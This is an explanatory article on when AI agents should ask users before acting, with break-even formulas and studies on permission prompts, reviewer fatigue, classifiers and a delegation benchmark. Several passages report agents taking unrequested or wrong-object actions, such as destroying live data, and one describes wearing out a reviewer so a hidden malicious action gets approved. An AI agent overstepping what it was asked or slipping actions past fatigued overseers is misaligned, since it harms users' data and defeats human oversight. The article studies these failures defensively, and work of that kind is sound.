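| Delete a folder on a disk | A handle to the folder, without following links | The real location of each item inside |
| Click "Save" | A reference to the page element | The button's label, and whether anything covers it |
| Buy a ticket for $600 or less | The identifier of that offer | Price and availability |

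The comparison is most reliable when the system that performs the action also makes the comparison, in the same operation. HTTP, the protocol that web services use, supports this. A program can ask a server to change or delete something on the condition that its version tag still matches the one the program saw earlier, and a server that supports such conditions will reject the request if the tag is different. An agent whose request was rejected would look at the document again and might then need to ask the user.

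Neither part of the rule corrects a bad choice by itself. In the PocketOS incident, the volume's ID was stable and still led to the company's live data. A comparison would have helped only if it had included whether the live system used that volume.

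## What questions and refusals cost

All of these checks sometimes stop an agent that was about to do the right thing. The user then has to answer a question, or comes back to find the work undone. A binding check is worth adding only if the wrong actions it prevents would do more harm than the interruptions it causes.

### When a binding check pays

Let q be the share of requests on which the check triggers a question, and w the share on which an unchecked agent would act on the wrong object. Let r be the share of those wrong actions that the check prevents. Let c be the loss from each question and L the loss from each wrong action, both in the same unit, such as seconds of the user's time.

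Without the check, the expected loss per request is wL. With the check, the user spends qc on questions and still loses (1 − r)wL to the errors it misses. The check pays when qc + (1 − r)wL < wL, which simplifies to

L/c > q/(r × w).

The right-hand side is the number of questions the user answers for each wrong action prevented. If it is ten, asking is worthwhile only if a wrong action is worse than answering ten questions.

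Babu and Indukuri's confidence gate asked or held back in 68.3% of runs. The direct agent took wrong actions in 26.0% of runs, and the gate prevented all of them, so r = 1 and the ratio is 0.683/0.26, or about 2.6 questions or refusals per error prevented. Almost any misdirected contract does more harm than three questions. But the researchers chose tasks that provoke errors. If the gate asked just as often in an office where the agent went wrong on 1% of requests, users would answer about 68 questions for each error prevented.

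Nobody has measured the everyday rates, so this example uses invented ones: the check leads to a question in 5% of requests (q = 0.05), 1% of requests would end in a wrong action without the check (w = 0.01), and the check prevents 80% of those wrong actions (r = 0.8). In 1,000 requests, there would be 50 questions, and eight of ten wrong actions would be prevented, or 6.25 questions for each one prevented.

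The formula assumes that every question gets a useful answer and that the agent then does the right thing. If nobody answers, perhaps because the agent is working overnight, the check can only refuse. In Babu and Indukuri's test, the confidence gate prevented 78 wrong actions but completed 127 fewer tasks than the direct agent. If a finished task is worth V and a wrong action does harm L, a gate that only refuses is worth using when 78L > 127V, so the harm must be more than about 1.6 times the value of a finished task. With the invented everyday rates, 42 of the 50 stopped requests would have gone well, so the harm must be more than 5.25 times that value.

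### Why deletions and messages come first

Some studies give a rough value for c. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment on permissions in which participants spent 3,414.6 seconds on 381 prompts, or about nine seconds each. With that value and the invented rates, a check is worthwhile if a wrong action would take up more than about 56 seconds of the user's time.

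An agent that opens the wrong launch plan can usually close it and open another in less time than that. Restoring a file from Google Drive's trash may also take less than a minute, if the user notices the mistake in time. But a permanently deleted plan may take a day to rewrite, and an email can't be taken back once the wrong Alex has read it. The check therefore makes sense for deletions and messages but not for most reads. Confidential records are an exception, because just reading one can do harm.

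Babu and Indukuri rank actions in a similar order. They rate reading as low risk, drafting as medium, sending, sharing and updating as high, and deleting, cancelling and closing as critical. A developer might adjust these ratings for actions that users can undo, since people can usually reopen a closed ticket.

The same reasoning can set the threshold for a single request. If p is the probability that the agent's choice is wrong, the agent should ask when pL > c, or p > c/L. For a file that takes 40 seconds to restore, it should ask only if it is at least 22% likely to be wrong. For a permanent deletion that would destroy eight hours of work, the threshold drops to 0.03%, so in practice the agent should ask nearly every time.

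Nine seconds is probably too low an estimate for a busy user. Yan's participants only had to supervise the agent, but a question on the job interrupts other work, and the agent may sit idle until the user returns.

Questions can also save time in long tasks, where later steps can build on an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model that schedules confirmations to minimise the total time users spend checking, diagnosing and redoing work. Eric Horvitz's older expected-utility model covered only single decisions, so they based theirs on how eight people in a preliminary study found and fixed agents' mistakes. In a study with 48 people, the scheduled confirmations cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking once at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. If an agent is about to spend 20 minutes revising a launch plan, asking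 which plan the user means before it starts wastes the least time.

### How often people catch a bad action

The strongest evidence against relying on users' answers comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

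The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who got through that many prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

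Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. Most importantly for binding checks, Anthropic planted dangerous commands rather than commands that acted on the wrong object. A command to delete the wrong launch plan looks ordinary, which might make it harder to catch. But users know their own files and colleagues, and might notice a wrong name that a paid tester would miss.

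If users in the invented example corrected only 13.6% of the wrong choices put to them, the check would still ask about eight of the ten wrong actions but would prevent only about one. The ratio would rise from 6.25 to 46, and the break-even loss from 56 seconds to about seven minutes. A check before permanent deletions would still be worthwhile under these assumptions, although most of the wrong deletions would go ahead.

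Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms users can judge, and it gives them more to disagree with. Users may give the same kind of attention to a question about which file they mean, although Anthropic's figures don't measure this.

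Even a careful user can find it hard to judge a prompt that shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of its 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

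### More questions, less attention

The break-even formula treats r as fixed, but a check that asks too often may reduce it. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 coding actions and a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

With C = 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through. When the software sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, as in the model, but they began at about 17% instead of 100%.

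An attacker could exploit the same effect. In another simulation, Turan hid one malicious action among 50 routine ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the guard asked the reviewer about 88% of the routine actions, which wore the reviewer out, and never succeeded when the guard asked about 26%. Someone who can add files to a shared drive might attack a binding check similarly, by creating enough lookalikes to make every request ambiguous.

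### What a more informative prompt costs

Developers can also improve what each prompt shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half about requests that broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

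| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

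The prompt that stated the consequence took about twice as long as the short description and led to fewer than half as many unsafe approvals. That is worth the extra time before a permanent deletion, but not before a read. The prompt's advantage over the log is less certain, because the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points and the 95% interval included zero.

The participants may have been unusually alert, because half of the requests were unsafe. None of the tests asked them to choose between objects that an instruction could refer to. Showing the exact arguments should help most when the user can recognise them, which is true of an email address but not of a Google Drive file ID.

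### Rules that users write in advance

Agents can also ask fewer questions if users decide some of them beforehand. Yan's experiment, run in August 2026, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

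| | Approved each action | Model decided first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved each action, but they also blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the approve-each group and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules also didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

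Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions, while their "allow" rules let through only 15. Seventeen of the 29 people asked about permanently deleting an old work timesheet agreed, although the task didn't require the deletion. The approval rates can't be compared cleanly between groups because people with "never" rules didn't see the corresponding prompts.

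Such categories are too broad to prevent most wrong-object actions. A rule to ask before "deleting something" doesn't distinguish one launch plan from another, so the user still has to notice from the prompt that the agent has chosen the wrong file. A "never" rule would prevent that mistake but also block the deletions the user wanted. Yan suggests narrower rules based on details such as the recipient, so a user could let the agent write freely to one Alex but require a prompt for anyone new.

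### Whether models know when to ask

An agent could skip most of its questions to the user if it could identify the ones that matter. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in October. Each scenario gave an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

The benchmark separates missing permission from missing facts because each requires a different question. If a user asks the agent to move the final report into an archive folder, and there are two files called final_report.pdf, the agent has permission to move a file but doesn't know which one. Only 12 scenarios were designed to lack a necessary fact, and in eight, at least two of the three student annotators chose asking for the missing fact as the response. The benchmark is therefore much better evidence about asking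 permission than about asking which object the user means.

Models were more cautious when judging an action than when carrying out the task. Pochampally reran 48 of the scenarios as tasks, giving the models tools and a way to ask the user but not showing them the proposed action. Every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 47.5% to 4.2%, Claude Sonnet 5 from 32.5% to 20.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.2% to 15.8%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. A model's answers about hypothetical actions are still a poor basis for estimating q for a working agent.

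Agreement with human judgements was also a poor guide to whether a system would respond to details that should change its decision. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for 15 phrases suggesting missing information and 14 words suggesting risk. It matched the annotators' answers in 69.1% of cases, more than all but two of the models. But the benchmark also contains 48 pairs of cases that differ in one feature, such as whether the agent would move a thumbnail to the trash or delete it permanently. The rule's decision changed in only nine of these pairs (19%), while the models responded as intended in 46% to 71%.

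The matched pairs are especially relevant to the break-even calculation, which implies that an agent should ask more readily when L is larger. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators more than any other model, at 73.4%, but across all 12 pairs about stakes it acted as often in the high-stakes version as in the low-stakes one. Making an action irreversible reduced how often models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. These effects are approximate because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way.

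The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy stated what required permission. They reached 97.3% to 100% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where the agent should act and cases where it should ask. Developers can probably get better results by specifying which actions require asking first than by leaving the agent to weigh the consequences itself. The agent would still have to notice when two objects fit an instruction, which these policy tests didn't measure.

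### "Allow this action?" or "Which Alex?"

Suppose an agent is about to email the launch plan to Alex Kumar, but the user meant Alex Chen. If the software asks "Allow this action?", the user has to spot the mistake. Asking "Alex Chen from launch or Alex Kumar from support?" instead shows the user both candidates, and the user probably knows which one they meant.

No published study appears to have compared how people supervising a software agent respond to these two questions. Babu and Indukuri recommend questions like the second one, but they didn't test whether users found them clear or easy to answer. Research in other settings gives some reasons to expect the second question to be an improvement.

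The largest trial comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. Some clinicians saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click to confirm them. Others had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering. Clicking to confirm reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and entering the details reduced them by 40%.

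The trial counted an error when a clinician withdrew an order and soon placed it for another patient. In interviews, clinicians confirmed that about three quarters of these cases were real mistakes, but the measure misses errors that nobody noticed. The result suggests that people pay more attention when they have to supply an identity than when they only approve one. Choosing between two Alexes is somewhere between supplying and approving, since the user has to select a person but doesn't have to remember the name.

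*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that re-entering the details took an average of 6.6 seconds. Columbia University's *Our Impact* puts the rate of wrong-patient orders at 58 per 100,000. If the software asks every time (q = 1) and prevents 40% of errors, it asks about 4,300 questions for each error it prevents. Those questions take about eight hours of clinicians' time, so asking is worthwhile only if a wrong order does more harm than losing that time. The true figure is probably lower, because the error rate is per order and one session can include several orders. When errors are rare, asking every time takes many hours for each error prevented, so a binding check should ask only when more than one candidate fits.

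Two small studies suggest that showing people the alternatives helps. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), 18 computer science students helped software work out which program they wanted. They answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than questions that made them supply or label examples, and took about as long. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), 48 people reviewed an agent's data analysis. They rarely considered other approaches on their own, but relied on the agent more critically when the software showed them some. The software showed these alternatives after the agent had finished, which would be too late if the task were sending an email.

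A question that describes the object can also draw out a more useful reply. *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) compared a robot that pointed at one object after another and asked "do you mean this object?" with one that described its guess. When the second robot asked about the apple on the bottom right, a person could reply "no, the apple on the top left", which rejected the guess and identified the intended apple in one turn.

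Choosing takes longer than confirming, though. *Did You Mean...?* (2023) paid people 5 cents to judge whether software had understood a request correctly, and 11 cents to pick the right reading from several. Both rates worked out at about $16 an hour, which implies roughly 11 seconds to confirm and 25 to choose. The people choosing could also rewrite the request if no option fitted. An agent's question needs a similar "neither" option for cases where the search missed the right object. When the candidates are other people's records, the options can reveal private details, as they did in the online-shop test.

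When an agent offers options, the software should also require the user to pick one. In DelegationBench, Pochampally answered the models' questions with a fixed reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then acted after 97.5% of the simple permission questions, where the reply made sense. It also acted after 65.0% of the questions that had offered an alternative, where "yes" left the user's choice unclear. If a hurried user answers "yes" to "Alex Chen or Alex Kumar?", an agent might take this as approval for the Alex it had already selected. Two buttons, one for each Alex, would prevent this.

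Some changes can reduce errors without asking the user anything. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined about 2.6 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph, though the study wasn't a randomised trial. Columbia University describes a newborn unit that added the mother's first name to babies' temporary names, so "Babygirl Jackson" became "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. Similarly, an agent could show a file's title, owner and last edit while it works, and colleagues could give their launch plans more distinctive names.
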